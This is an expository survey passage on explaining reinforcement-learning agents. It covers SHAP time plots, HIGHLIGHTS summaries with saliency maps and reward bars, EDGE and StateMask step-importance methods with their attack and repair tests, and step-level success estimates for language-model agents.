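### Why a low score can go with a fall

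Averaging over time may hide inputs that matter only briefly. Suppose one input adds 1 to a torque at ten steps out of 1,000 and nothing at the others, while another adds 0.05 at every step. Their mean absolute contributions are 0.01 and 0.05. If the robot regains its balance during those ten steps, losing the first input could be far worse than losing the second, despite its lower average.

However, the experiment doesn't show that averaging over time is the cause. Engelhardt and colleagues tested only one kind of summary and didn't compare it with one that keeps the timing. A more direct test might be to hide an input for a few steps at a time, or to check whether the largest SHAP value in an episode predicts falls better than the mean does.

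They suggest the real reason may be that SHAP can't handle interactions between inputs. In their experiment, hiding several inputs together often made the agent fail completely, even when it could manage without any one of them. This could happen if, for example, two inputs both indicated how far the robot was leaning. The policy might need only one of them, and separate scores wouldn't show that either could replace the other.

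The stability of the task may also matter. Hopper can fall and cannot recover, so a small error in one torque may end the episode, while a similar error might only slow Swimmer, which cannot fall. Engelhardt and colleagues speculate that surprising breakdowns are more likely in unstable environments, but they leave the question to future research.

Hiding an input can also put a robot in situations that were rare when the scores were calculated. A well-trained robot seldom starts to fall, so a random sample of its states may include very few in which it has to catch itself. An input that matters only in those states would get a low score even if every SHAP value in the sample were correct.

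Finally, the scores measure how much each feature matters to the torques, while the test measures how much it matters to the return. The two can differ, as SVERL's behaviour and outcome explanations can. Engelhardt and colleagues considered calculating SHAP values for the return instead, but decided against it because of the extra computation. FastSVERL, by Beechey and Şimşek, has since reduced the computation needed for that kind of explanation.

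*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes separate tests for the two kinds of importance. The researchers test how much an input matters for the outcome by cutting its connections to the policy network and calculating how much a patient's probability of survival changes in their model. They test how much it matters for the choice of treatment by shuffling its values and measuring how much the policy's choices change. They can run the second test on each state separately, so it doesn't require an average over the whole policy.

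### Seventy steps of Swimmer

Engelhardt and colleagues also plotted Swimmer's SHAP values step by step. Their plot covers about 70 steps, or roughly two strokes, and has 16 curves, one for each pairing of the eight inputs with the two motors. The actual torques appear above the curves.

The plot shows much of what the scores leave out. The sideways speed of the front tip has a large influence on one motor and hardly any on the other. The plot also shows the direction and timing of that influence. The tip speed's contribution to the first motor falls steeply from positive to negative around step 10 and rises steeply again around step 25.

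The tip speed makes a large contribution throughout, with the same sign as the torque. The SHAP values and the average torque have to add up to the actual torque, so when the torque jumps, the SHAP values must jump as well. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the tip speed suddenly became more or less important at those steps.

For example, suppose a motor's torque is +1 whenever the tip moves left and −1 whenever it moves right, and the tip spends half its time moving each way. The average torque is 0, so the SHAP value of the tip's movement is always either +1 or −1. It jumps every time the tip changes direction, even though the policy follows the same rule and depends on that input equally at every step.

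The plot shows only about 70 of the episode's 1,000 steps. Swimmer repeats the same movement, so the two strokes shown probably represent the rest fairly well. If a robot stumbled once in an episode, the choice of which steps to plot would matter much more. A similar plot for HalfCheetah would need 102 curves.

### The RL-SHAP diagram

Researchers had already plotted SHAP values over time. Saulières reproduces a 2020 chart with one curve per input for an agent that controls a machine. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) introduced the RL-SHAP diagram, which shows each input's value alongside its influence on the action.

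Their agent drives a car along a single lane. At each step, it chooses a number from −1 (hardest braking) to +1 (full acceleration). Its seven inputs are its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two speed limits and the distances to them. The diagram has a strip for the action and one for each input, with the distance travelled along the bottom. The line in each input's strip shows its value, and is red where the input pushed the car to accelerate, blue where it pushed the car to slow down, and grey where it had little effect.

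On the test route, the speed limit rises to 33.3 metres per second at about 250 m. At 270 m, the car is accelerating as hard as it can. The current speed limit adds 1.45 to the baseline action of 0.08, and the other six inputs together subtract about 0.53, which gives an action of 1.0. About 30 m later, a lower limit is coming up, and the main influence becomes the distance to that limit, which accounts for most of the drop in the action.

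The strips for the speed limit after next are mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues conclude that this information seems less important to the agent. The route may be the reason instead. The car's view extends only 150 m ahead, and there were never two changes of limit within that range, so the distance to the later one stayed at 150 m for the whole drive. Liessner and colleagues also built their SHAP explainer from the states of this drive, so the background value for that distance was 150 m too. SHAP assigns no importance to an input that never differs from its background value, even if the policy would rely on it heavily on a road where the limit changed more often.

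The diagram suits this task because the agent has only one action and the inputs are familiar to anyone who drives. Engelhardt and colleagues praise it as a visual aid for this simple problem, but note that it is harder to apply when an agent has several actions. HalfCheetah would need six diagrams with 17 input strips each. Many of the strips would show how fast joints turn, and few readers would know what to expect from them.

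### Averages and time curves together

*SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library, produces a heatmap with a row for each input and a column for each episode. In an example with 50 episodes of an agent learning to balance a pole, the pole's angle gradually becomes the most influential input. The heatmap keeps the episodes in order, but each column combines all the steps in its episode.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of chart to explain an agent that controls a factory's air compressors. Bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values rank air pressure first in every version of the system. Scatter plots show that low pressure raises the compressors' output and high pressure reduces it. A third set of charts breaks down nine single decisions, one for each combination of low,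 medium or high pressure with low, medium or high expected demand. The fourth set plots how SHAP values change over time as either demand or pressure rises and falls while the other stays constant. Holding one input constant makes the curves easy to interpret, but they may look quite different on an ordinary day at the factory, when both inputs change together.

Bezold and colleagues summed each input's SHAP values across the compressors, so all four kinds of chart explain the machines' combined output. If an input moves 0.3 units of output from one compressor to another, its contributions of −0.3 and +0.3 sum to zero. This may be one reason the inputs for the compressors' current levels generally had small SHAP values, since a policy might use them mainly to divide the work between machines. Bezold and colleagues offer two other explanations: the policy may give priority to pressure and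 demand, or the choice of compressor may make little difference to efficiency. Calculating SHAP values separately for each compressor would help tell these explanations apart.

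## HIGHLIGHTS: showing a few decisive moments, with and without reasons

Most people would find it easier to watch an agent play a game than to make sense of 102 curves. Whole games take too long to watch, so *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm that picks out a few short video clips. Each clip shows the agent's steps in order, which an average cannot do, but viewers have to guess the reasons for them. Two later studies added reasons to the clips, one using saliency maps and the other using a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected.

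### Choosing the clips

HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state *s* by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A small gap means the agent's next action hardly matters. Amir and Amir give the example of a driver in a city who could take this turn or the next one and arrive at about the same time. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap there is large.

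The algorithm runs the agent through simulated games, calculates the gap at every step and keeps a fixed number of clips. When a state has a larger gap than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaces that clip with a new one. In the original experiments, it ran 50 games of Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each: the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. To prevent overlaps, it ignored roughly the next 50 states after choosing one, so it would miss an even more decisive moment 20 steps later.

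Important moments are often alike. In Pac-Man, the gap tends to be large whenever a ghost is close, so all five clips could show narrow escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one in the collection and replaces that one if the new gap is larger. Suppose the collection holds a narrow escape with a gap of 8 and a power pill with a gap of 3, and the agent then makes another escape with a gap of 9. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the power pill, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would drop the first escape.

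Even varied clips may not represent the whole game. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) needed ten states to represent 1,000 states of Pac-Man while they tuned their saliency maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV found good ones only when the researchers required very large differences between states. With a weaker requirement, its choices worked less well than random ones.

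### What a large gap misses

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, right or back in three different situations, with these Q-values:

| Situation | Left | Right | Back | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If there were room for only one clip, HIGHLIGHTS would choose A because of the mistake Pac-Man avoided there. Going back might be a bad move because of a ghost, which a viewer could see. But Pac-Man's real choice was between left and right, which were both good moves, and the clip wouldn't show why it went left.

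The summary would leave out situation B. Many steps in a game are routine like this one, and a summary is meant to omit them. However, close choices between good actions can also reveal an agent's preferences, such as a driver slightly favoring the right-hand lane.

HIGHLIGHTS can also miss a slow build-up. At each of ten steps in a row, a bad choice might lose the agent 1 point. Ten bad choices would lose it more points than the mistake in A, but no single gap would be larger than 1. If the build-up leads straight to a crisis, the 29 states before the crisis may include some of it. Otherwise viewers will never see it.

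The gap also depends on the Q-values of actions the agent never takes. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the worst action may be irrelevant when there are many actions, and that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise moments that people would consider important. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the action an agent rates worst may not actually be bad, so a measure based on it can underestimate how critical a state is.

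### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when the best agent was compared with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

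A second experiment, with 48 people, compared the two versions of the algorithm. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV gave better results for the pair of weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. The two versions did not differ significantly for the other pairs.

Viewers supplied their own reasons for what the agent did. One was impressed by how well Pac-Man had "baited the ghosts", but the clip would look the same whether the agent was luring the ghosts or heading for a power pill while they happened to follow.

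People's confidence also did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, they judged the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

### Adding saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, laid saliency maps over the clips to show which parts of the screen influenced the agent. They used the Atari version of Pac-Man, in which the agent receives only pixels and chooses among nine joystick actions. Some of these, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect. An agent may ignore some actions and never learn accurate Q-values for them, which makes the lowest Q-value uninformative. The researchers therefore measured importance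 as the highest Q-value minus the second-highest. In the example above, this rule would select C.

They trained three agents. One earned the game's usual points, one earned points only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's score for an action and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons that produced it, until it reaches the pixels. Viewers saw the result as green highlighting.

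Each of the 133 participants saw one of four kinds of summary, made of either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. For each agent, they selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them.

| Summary | Better agent chosen | Score for selecting objects |
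| --- | --- | --- |
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing the moments well made more difference than adding maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved object scores with and without maps. They also significantly improved people's choice of agent, but only among those who saw no maps.

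The maps had no significant effect on either measure, though there were hints of a benefit in two comparisons. People who saw random clips chose the better agent more often if they also had maps (p = 0.062), and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the strategies better with maps, scoring 2.13 on average instead of 1.50 (p = 0.088). The maps seemed to help people notice that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, while the well-chosen clips helped them recognise goals such as power pills.

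The effect may have been weak partly because many participants ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the strategy task mentioned the green highlighting. The highlighting was also hard to follow in a moving video. The agent made a decision once every four frames, and the researchers filled in the frames between with a blend of two maps, so most of the highlighting on screen didn't belong to any one decision.

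In pilot studies, a few people misread the maps, thinking an agent was good because its attention was spread widely when it hadn't yet learned where to look. Even an expert would have had trouble using the maps to explain a particular move, such as why the agent went left instead of right, because the researchers found in their own checks that the maps barely differed between actions.

### The case against saliency maps

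A map can also mislead people who read it carefully. Atrey and colleagues, whose Breakout tests cast doubt on the story about tunnels, also ran two experiments in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Their maps often highlighted the on-screen score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's performance to different degrees, but the highlighting stayed much the same. A viewer might correctly guess from the map that the score mattered, but couldn't tell which changes to it would harm performance most.

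In the other experiment, the saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies as they came near, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close ones. Atrey and colleagues measured enemies' distance and highlighting over 1,000 frames and found no substantial link between the two. When they moved enemies closer or further away, the highlighting hardly changed. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent, then altering the game to test those hypotheses.

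Huber, Limmer and André object that Atrey and colleagues relied on inspecting maps by eye to form and check their hypotheses. Huber's team instead ran automatic tests on five methods that hide or alter parts of the image, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. One test starts with the whole screen hidden and uncovers the pixels in order of importance. If the map is accurate, the agent's support for its original action should return quickly.

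Another test scrambles the network's learned weights one layer at a time, which ought to change the map. Scrambling the final layer changed the maps from a well-known blurring method less than those from a very similar method that covers patches of the screen. The final layer produces a separate value for each action, so the blurring maps may reveal little about why the agent preferred one action to another.

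These tests answer only part of the objection, because they don't check what people infer from the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described saliency maps in this field as primarily exploratory, and identified only two studies that had moved towards analysing them systematically.

### Splitting a Q-value by source of reward

Septon and colleagues tried a different kind of reason. *Reward decomposition* splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different sources of reward. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each source *c* and adds them together to choose an action:

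$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

With some invented numbers, situation A might break down like this:

| Move | Normal pills | Power pills | Dying | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 4 | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| Right | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Back | 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The clip didn't show that Pac-Man goes left for the power pill, even though going right is safer. Another agent could have the same three totals but expect all 10 points on the left to come from normal pills, and its clip might look identical.

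The breakdown is also incomplete, because it doesn't show which parts of the screen led the agent to expect a power pill or how many moves away the pill is.

Unlike a saliency map, the breakdown is part of how the agent chooses its actions, so Septon and colleagues consider it more faithful. The agent's expectations can still be wrong, though. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out a drawback: developers have to design the agent and its reward function to provide this breakdown. On the driving task, Septon and colleagues found that an agent with split rewards performed about as well as an ordinary one.

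### What the reward bars added

Septon and colleagues ran one study with their motorway agents and another with Pac-Man. The driving agents earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, in different proportions. The Fast and Furious agent, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. One Pac-Man agent favoured normal pills, another favoured power pills, and the third favoured the ghosts, which turn blue and can be eaten for a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pill.

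For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 participants remained in the driving study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Four groups saw either random moments or HIGHLIGHTS moments, with or without bar charts of the split Q-values. Each summary had eight moments in the driving study and five in the Pac-Man study. The groups without charts watched short videos, while those with charts saw still images because the bars change from one state to the next.

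The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, whether the moments were random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in Pac-Man, and only for people without the bars. For people with the bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

The combination looked more useful when an agent valued two rewards almost equally. The table shows how often people gave the right answer in two such cases: whether Fast and Furious preferred speeding up to changing lanes, and whether the ghost-hunting agent preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

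| Summary | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

In the driving case, the bars account for most of the improvement. HIGHLIGHTS may have added a little more, but the uncertainty ranges for the two groups with bars overlap (41–69% and 34–54%), so the extra gain could be due to chance. In the Pac-Man case, the bars added almost nothing once people had HIGHLIGHTS moments. No group's answers about the ghosts were more accurate than guessing among the three options, which would be right a third of the time.

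The bars may have contributed to that difficulty. Their height shows how much reward the agent expects from a source, which depends on both how plentiful the source is and how much the agent values each item. The maze is full of normal pills, and Septon and colleagues had noticed that an agent without special weights concentrated on them even though each was worth the least. The ghost-hunting agent's bars for ghosts and normal pills were similar in height, so a reader could easily have misjudged its priorities.

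It is also hard to tell how much of the bars' advantage came from the format, since the groups with bars saw stills and the others saw videos. Septon and colleagues suggest that the task may have favored the bars too much, because it asked about the preferences that the bars display. Participants with bars gave better answers but were not correspondingly more confident or satisfied.

Both this study and the one with saliency maps tested what people had learned about an agent in general, and neither asked participants to explain a single decision. In the Pac-Man study, the charts covered only the action the agent chose, so participants couldn't compare it with the alternatives. They would have seen the top row of the table for situation A, but not the row that shows what Pac-Man gave up by not going right.

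### Later alternatives to the original clips

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, went on to show people the outcome of an action the agent did not take. Their method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for several more steps, and displays the result alongside what really happened. On the motorway, viewers see a second car split off from the agent's car and drive away. In two user studies, people who saw both COViz and the reward bars understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one of them. For situation A, the combination would show where going right leads and which rewards the agent expected there.

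COViz can also choose which moments to show. It compares the agent's estimated value of the state at the end of each path and selects the moments where these values differ most. This avoids prioritizing a moment just because one terrible action was available.

Other researchers changed the rule for choosing clips to suit different questions. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that the largest gaps tend to show an agent at its best, and adds further criteria. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that a good agent and a poor one may act alike in the most important states, so their HIGHLIGHTS clips can look similar. Its algorithm looks for states where the two agents disagree. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, an interactive tool for exploring an agent's behaviour through visual demonstrations. HIGHLIGHTS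 has become a standard baseline, including for the written summaries in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

Later evidence doesn't always favour local explanations. *xSRL* (2024) reports studies in which 270 participants answered questions about safe and unsafe agents. For unsafe agents, people given only a global explanation answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for people given only local explanations. For safe agents, the figures were 74% and 69%. Because Septon and colleagues used different methods and questions, these results don't contradict theirs, but they do make it risky to generalise from the success of the reward bars.

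Veronese and colleagues criticise this line of work for relying only on user studies for evaluation. One recent exception is *Know your Trajectory* (2025), in which Clifford, Jay and colleagues tested the Q-value gap by computer. They object that the gap can be large even when an agent is almost indifferent between several good actions, as in situation A. They multiplied the gap by various other measures, averaged the result over each recorded run, and checked whether the top five runs were good.

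In a lunar-landing game, the runs selected by the plain gap had an average reward of 117, and all lasted the maximum 1,000 steps. Multiplying the gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal raised the average reward of the selected runs to 207 and cut their average length to 319 steps. Multiplying it by the agent's decisiveness, which addresses their objection more directly, raised the average reward only to 121. The large improvement therefore came from favouring runs that were going well. This helps find successes, but someone looking for an agent's weaknesses also needs to see its failures.

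To examine individual steps, Clifford and colleagues took the best run, returned to each state in turn, blocked the original action and let the agent continue. In the landing game, every alternative earned a lower reward. They found this approach less informative for fully trained agents, whose runs are nearly all equally good, and suggested looking for the few critical states within a single run instead.

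## EDGE and its successors: which steps decided how the episode ended

An agent playing a round of Pong can take up to 200 steps, but it gets only one reward, when somebody misses the ball. That reward depends on who won the round, and it doesn't identify which steps decided the result. HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's Q-values to find important moments, but these are only the agent's expectations of future reward. Other researchers start from how episodes actually ended and work out which steps the result depended on.

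### Predicting the result from the steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The model is designed so that a person can read off how much weight it gives each step. The method needs only recordings of the agent, not its network or Q-values.

The model works in three stages:

1. A recurrent neural network reads the episode in order and turns each state and action into a short list of numbers called an *embedding*. The network has a memory, so each embedding also reflects the steps before it. A small second network converts the last embedding into one for the whole episode.
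2. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs, gives each step *t* a value *f*<sub>*t*</sub>.
3. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to predict the final reward:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_T f_T$$

The weight *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is the importance of step *t*. In games that end in a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each result and turns the two sums into probabilities.

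In the second stage, the model measures the similarity of two steps by comparing both the steps and the episodes they come from:

$$k = \alpha_t^2\,k_t(h,h') + \alpha_e^2\,k_e(e,e')$$

Here *h* and *h′* are the embeddings of the two steps, *e* and *e′* are those of their episodes, and the model learns how much weight to give each comparison. Both *k*<sub>*t*</sub> and *k*<sub>*e*</sub> equal 1 for identical embeddings and fall towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. The model can therefore apply what it learns about one fast return in Pong to similar returns in other rounds.

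Each weight belongs to a position in the episode, so step 150 has the same weight in every round, whether the ball is next to the paddle or at the far side of the screen. Guo and colleagues therefore call the weights a global explanation. To explain a single round, they suggest starting with the heavily weighted steps and adding any others that are closely correlated with them according to the Gaussian process. They also tried calculating new weights for each episode, but this version had slightly lower fidelity.

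EDGE tested its model on Pong and two games between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shoot-out. After training on more than 20,000 episodes of each game, the model correctly predicted the results of over 99% of new episodes.

That accuracy doesn't show that the weights identify the decisions that led to the result. The last few steps of a lost Pong round reveal the result because they show the ball going past the paddle, even if the agent could no longer prevent it. EDGE highlighted those steps in a losing round, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the agent lost because it was out of position, but the mistake that put it there may have come earlier.

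### Replacing important steps with random ones

Guo and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the highlighted steps by changing the agent's actions there. They had to replay the game rather than edit the recording, because a different action leads to different states afterwards. They took the steps with the highest importance and found the longest unbroken run among them. Then they replayed the game up to that point, made the agent act at random for the length of the run, and let it finish the game normally.

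Their fidelity score compares the length of the run with the change in the final reward:

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{steps replaced}}{\text{steps in the episode}}\right) - \log\left(\frac{\text{change in reward}}{\text{largest possible change}}\right)$$

A lower score is better. If random actions at 10 of 200 steps cause the largest possible change, the score is about −3.0. If random actions at 20 steps cause half that change, the score is about −1.6.

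EDGE scored better than the four other kinds of explanation in all three games. In a further test, it also did better than choosing the states the agent valued most highly. A state's value is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be high because the agent has already done the hard part.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the test examines only one unbroken run of steps. If two moments far apart decided a game, the test would check at most one of them.

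### Finding weak points and repairing them

The same information can help an attacker. Guo and colleagues used EDGE to find the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 games the agent had won. They then made the agent act at random at those 30 steps in 500 new games. Its win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, compared with 20 to 30 points when the steps were picked using other methods. In the two robot games it fell by 35 and 43 points, but the difference between EDGE and the best alternative was small and not statistically significant.

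To repair the agent, they collected games it had lost and replayed each one 10 times, with random actions at five consecutive important steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored its states and actions in a table. From then on, the agent looked up each state in the table and used the stored action if it found a match. The supplement to *EDGE* gives the gains in win rate, in percentage points, for different numbers of replays:

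| Game | 10 replays | 20 replays | 30 replays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | +2.8 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.9 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.2 | +4.0 | +3.9 |

Running more replays revealed more ways to win but didn't always help, most clearly in Pong. Guo and colleagues explain that the same state can occur in games the agent would lose and in games it would win, so an action that rescues one game can ruin another. The table records that an action once worked but not why, so the agent can't tell when to use it.

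### StateMask: learning which steps can be random

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which shares three of EDGE's four authors, builds the random actions into the explanation method itself. It trains a second agent, the *mask*, which at every step either leaves the first agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. The mask is trained to replace many actions while keeping the expected total reward as close as possible to the original. A state's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the action alone.

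In Pong, the mask learned to randomise actions while the ball was flying towards the opponent, when the paddle's movements hardly matter, and to leave actions unchanged as the ball came back. Unlike EDGE's fixed weights, the mask's scores depend on the state, so they can change with the ball's position from one round to the next.

Over ten games, adding the mask changed the agents' expected reward by 5% on average and 15% at most. StateMask had better fidelity scores than EDGE in every game, and attacks based on it did more damage. With random actions at 10% of the steps, attacks based on StateMask lowered the win rate by 85 points in Pong and 36 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, compared with 63 and 3 for EDGE. However, Guo and colleagues had measured a fall of 29 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass when they used EDGE to attack 20 steps, so the size of StateMask's lead may depend heavily on the set-up.

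Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which method's highlighted steps best matched their intuition. Most chose StateMask (71% for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one). This measures how plausible the highlighted steps seem to people, whose intuitions about an agent can be wrong.

Because the mask aims to keep the expected total unchanged, it can miss important steps whose effects offset each other. Suppose a random action at one step would lose the agent a point on average, and a random action at another would gain it a point because its usual action there is a mistake. The mask could randomise both without changing the expected total, so both steps would look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

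*RICE* (2024) simplified the training by giving the mask a bonus for each action it randomises, and reported similar fidelity with less computation. It also starts further training from the most important states, so the agent gets more practice at them.

### One score for a whole run

EDGE and StateMask start with a result and divide the responsibility for it among the steps. Clifford and colleagues went the other way. They gave each step a score and averaged the scores to rank whole runs:

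$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\,\Delta Q(s_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of steps in the run, and Δ*Q* is the Q-value gap from HIGHLIGHTS. In the version that worked best, *R* is the value of the current state divided by the value of the final state, which measures closeness to the goal.

This version picked much better runs of the lunar-landing game but made little difference in Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height in as few steps as possible. The five top-ranked runs in Acrobot took 68.8 steps on average, compared with 70.0 when the researchers used the Q-value gap alone.

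Two runs with quite different turning points can have the same score. In an invented example, a spacecraft lands twice, in four steps each time. The goal term is 0.25 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and third, and 1 at the last.

| Step | Goal term | Gap in run A | Score in run A | Gap in run B | Score in run B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
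| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | | 1.75 | | 1.75 |

In run A, the critical step is the first, perhaps because the craft is spinning and has to correct itself at once. In run B it is the last, when the craft brakes just above the ground. An engineer who saw only the two averages wouldn't know which part of either landing to examine. The goal term also shrinks a gap of 16 near the start so that it counts no more than a gap of 4 at the end.

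Clifford and colleagues recover some of this detail by blocking the chosen run's actions one at a time. In Acrobot, every alternative took longer than the run their score selected, but some alternatives were faster than the run selected by the Q-value gap alone. In the landing game, too, some alternatives earned higher rewards than the run selected by the gap.

Clifford and colleagues present these comparisons as an answer to "Why this, and not that?" The comparisons show what would probably have happened otherwise. But they chose the run with the best outcome from the five top-ranked ones, so one would expect most alternatives to look worse. And an action can turn out better than the alternatives even if the agent took it for an unrelated reason.

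### Success estimates for language-model agents

Language models now work as agents too, and many of their tasks end with a single result of success or failure. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It began sensibly by searching the shelves, then invented a drawer that didn't exist and never recovered. The final result was a failure, which doesn't show that the first few steps were good.

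Kaur and colleagues estimated the expected final reward after each step. They had the agent finish the episode many times from the history up to that step, then averaged the final rewards. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed, for example, the estimate is 0.7.

Next, they labelled steps as successful or failing with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that compares a new case with a collection of known ones. Suppose the collection contains 99 successful steps and 99 failing ones, and a new step has an estimate of 0.8. If only 4 of the failing steps had estimates that high, the new step would be unusual for a failure, with a p-value of (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If 39 of the successful steps had estimates of 0.8 or lower, its p-value as a success would be 0.40. Only the second p-value exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Kaur and colleagues used, so the step counts as successful. The method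 limits each kind of labelling error to 10%, as long as new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones.

Finally, they tested whether the model's internal activity reflected these labels by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the label from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. The agent was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, which they had trained on expert demonstrations in two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (school-level science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). The table gives the range of probe accuracies over four layers and steps 2 to 10.

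| Tasks | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 83–100% |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 50–100% |
| ALFWorld | 60–95% |

Kaur and colleagues suggest that the probes did worse in ALFWorld because it rewards only finished tasks, while ScienceWorld also rewards sub-goals. Chance may also have played a part. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each came from only 20 examples. With so few, 60% would be hard to tell from guessing.

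A probe can find information that the agent never uses. To test more directly whether the agent uses it, Kaur and colleagues pushed the model's activity towards the "success" direction at step 3 in ScienceWorld. This improved the model's accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three more resource-intensive methods. They call the result preliminary, and it is weak evidence that the direction affects what the agent does.

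*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) distinguishes the probability of completing a task from the expected reward. In ALFWorld, the two are equal for a task worth 1 point, but in ScienceWorld, an average reward of 0.5 might mean that half the continuations completed every sub-goal or that all of them completed half the sub-goals.

A high estimate also doesn't mean that the latest step helped. If the chance of success after four successive steps is 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the last three steps all look successful, but only the second improved the odds. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this improvement directly for steps in a language model's written reasoning about mathematics. They calculate each step's *advantage*:

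$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the probability, before the step, of reaching a given answer, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability after it. Both were estimated by sampling 50 continuations from each point.

For a long task, sampling this much may take hundreds or thousands of extra runs. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge each step instead. They gave the models complete recordings of ALFWorld tasks with the outcome labels hidden. When they asked whether the task would succeed after a given action, one model scored actions that completed a sub-goal only 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the action had helped, the difference was 0.36. The first question has the same answer for every action in a recording, because they all lead to the same final result.

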